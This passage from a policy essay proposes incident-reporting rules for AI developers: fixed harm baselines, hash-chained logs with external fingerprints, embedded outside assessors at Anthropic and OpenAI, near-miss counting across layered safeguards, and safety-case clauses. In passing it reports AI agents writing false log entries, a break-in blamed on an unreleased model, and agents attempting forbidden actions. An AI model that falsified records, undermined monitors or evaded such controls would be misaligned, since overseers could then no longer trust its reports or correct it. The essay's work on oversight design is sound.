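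A developer could also defeat the limit without breaking any rule. If its software catches 80% of the relevant conversations and a new version catches 70%, the flagged rate would stay flat even if the true rate rose by 14%. The developer should therefore have to run the old version alongside the new one for a while. If the developer recalculates the baseline every quarter, a rise of 4% a quarter would never breach a 10% limit but would add up to 60% in three years. A baseline fixed on a set date would reveal this growth. Slow growth is a realistic worry. In an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations that Gomez and colleagues cite, severe "disempowerment potential" was rare but became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

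Measuring against a baseline also means accepting the existing level of harm, even if 100,000 people a week is far too many. British financial regulators require firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable, and an AI regulator could similarly set an absolute limit.

None of this can start immediately, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things and publish occasional studies, not continuous figures. Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on categories of harm first, then requiring continuous monitoring, and only then setting limits.

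### Keeping logs that nobody can quietly change

All these remedies use the developer's own records, so a regulator needs some assurance that nobody has altered them. GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include retaining evidence and securing the monitoring systems.

A company can make a log tamper-resistant by chaining its entries together. A program computes a short fingerprint of each entry, and the next entry includes that fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the one in the next entry. An insider could recompute the whole chain, so the company also sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body, perhaps every hour. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents, but once it has been sent, an inspector can detect changes to any earlier entry.

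The chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged, and it would preserve a false entry, such as the ones OpenAI's agents made during the Hugging Face incident. The logging software therefore has to run where the agent can't reach it and record the agent's actions directly rather than rely on its reports.

### Outside assessors inside the laboratories

Logs are only useful if someone independent reads them. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

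METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that METR may say publicly what access it actually received, and that its findings can cover incidents as well as general risks.

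METR's reviews suggest that seeing internal records can change a grade. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an October review that 春夏冬 describes, METR saw unpublished examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitors had responded, and concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public version of the report suggested.

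Redactions can still leave the public with little to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in the predefined categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions they affected.

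OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project that includes checking whether models have tried to undermine controls during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of narrower access, which Transluce says isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms on redaction and welcomes the programme, but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

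| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, which it interprets | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
| Other restrictions | No customer data or legally privileged material, and usually no details of model architecture | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
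| Can the assessor disclose the restrictions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce's restriction on internal models matters most here, because OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face break-in mainly on a model it had never released. Under these terms, an assessor who found a similar incident couldn't publish results about the model involved. The full report still goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management would see it.

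In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the groups assessing OpenAI can't read its internal messages and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Internal messages would be particularly useful for classifying incidents because they show what staff knew and when.

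All these arrangements are voluntary, and the published terms don't give assessors a formal role in grading incidents. A law could let assessors send the regulator a confidential notice whenever they see an event that meets a trigger, and bar the developer from redacting that notice. Companies have a fair interest in keeping trade secrets out of public reports, but much less reason to keep a serious incident from a regulator that must keep it confidential.

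### Choosing which near misses to report

GovAI recommends requiring near-miss reports and covering models in training, evaluation and internal use. The federal practices advise companies to set indicators and severity scores for near misses in advance. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require such reports, although aviation and finance have long learned from near misses.

The difficulty is the number of attempts. Suppose agents try 10,000 forbidden actions in a year, and each of three successive safeguards stops 90% of the attempts that reach it.

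| Safeguard | Attempts that reach it | Attempts it stops |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Second | 1,000 | 900 |
| Third | 100 | 90 |

Suppose safeguards block all but ten of 10,000 attempts. If every blocked attempt counted as a near miss, the developer would have to file 9,990 reports, nearly all about safeguards working as intended. If only the attempts blocked by the last safeguard counted, it would file 90. Those 90 are the most informative because they show how often only one safeguard prevented an incident. An inspector can check which safeguard stopped an action, whereas the federal test of a "reasonably foreseeable" risk requires a prediction.

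A developer could game this rule by adding a pointless fourth safeguard, so that the third was no longer the last. An assessor inside the company would be in a good position to notice this.

Voluntary reports can also help, but the reporter chooses how to label the incident. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems, neither by AI agents, and called both near misses. In one, attackers stole an access key for AI models and used a substantial amount of METR's credit. "Near miss" is a generous label for an attack that caused a loss, even though METR had no obvious wish to hide it.

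### Confining the judgement that remains

No list will cover everything an agent might do inside a company, so a scheme still needs a clause for serious events that nobody foresaw. Some events on the list also require judgement. For example, someone has to decide whether a model's answer gave real help with a weapon.

A developer can do part of this judging in advance. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would require developers to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before release. Any event that weakens a claim in the safety case would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. If the pharmacy in the earlier example had claimed that no message could reach a patient without a pharmacist's approval, the agent's first unapproved text would have contradicted that claim, even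 if staff had caught the error within ten minutes.

Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released systems, though he notes that developers could also write such documents for internal use. The larger problem is that developers would write the claims themselves and could make them too vague to disprove. Almost nothing would contradict "Our safeguards are robust," for example. A regulator or outside assessor would therefore have to reject claims that no event could disprove.

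For everything else, the clause could apply whenever a monitor raises an alert above a set level. The developer would have to report the event unless it could show the event was minor, much as HIPAA presumes a breach. If it decided not to report, it would have to record within a day what staff saw, who decided, why, and what new evidence would change the decision. OpenAI's on-call staff might still have let the evaluation continue on 27 June, but they would have had to explain in writing why the activity was harmless. A colleague who had seen agents online a month earlier might have read that explanation.

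A developer could avoid the clause by making its monitors less sensitive, so it should also have to tell the regulator before changing the set level.

A reviewer can also use the records to check a developer's decisions later by reading only a sample. If 2% of the decisions not to report are wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and reading 150 raises the chance to about 95%. The sample should include some alerts that have no written decision, since a developer with something to hide may not have written one.
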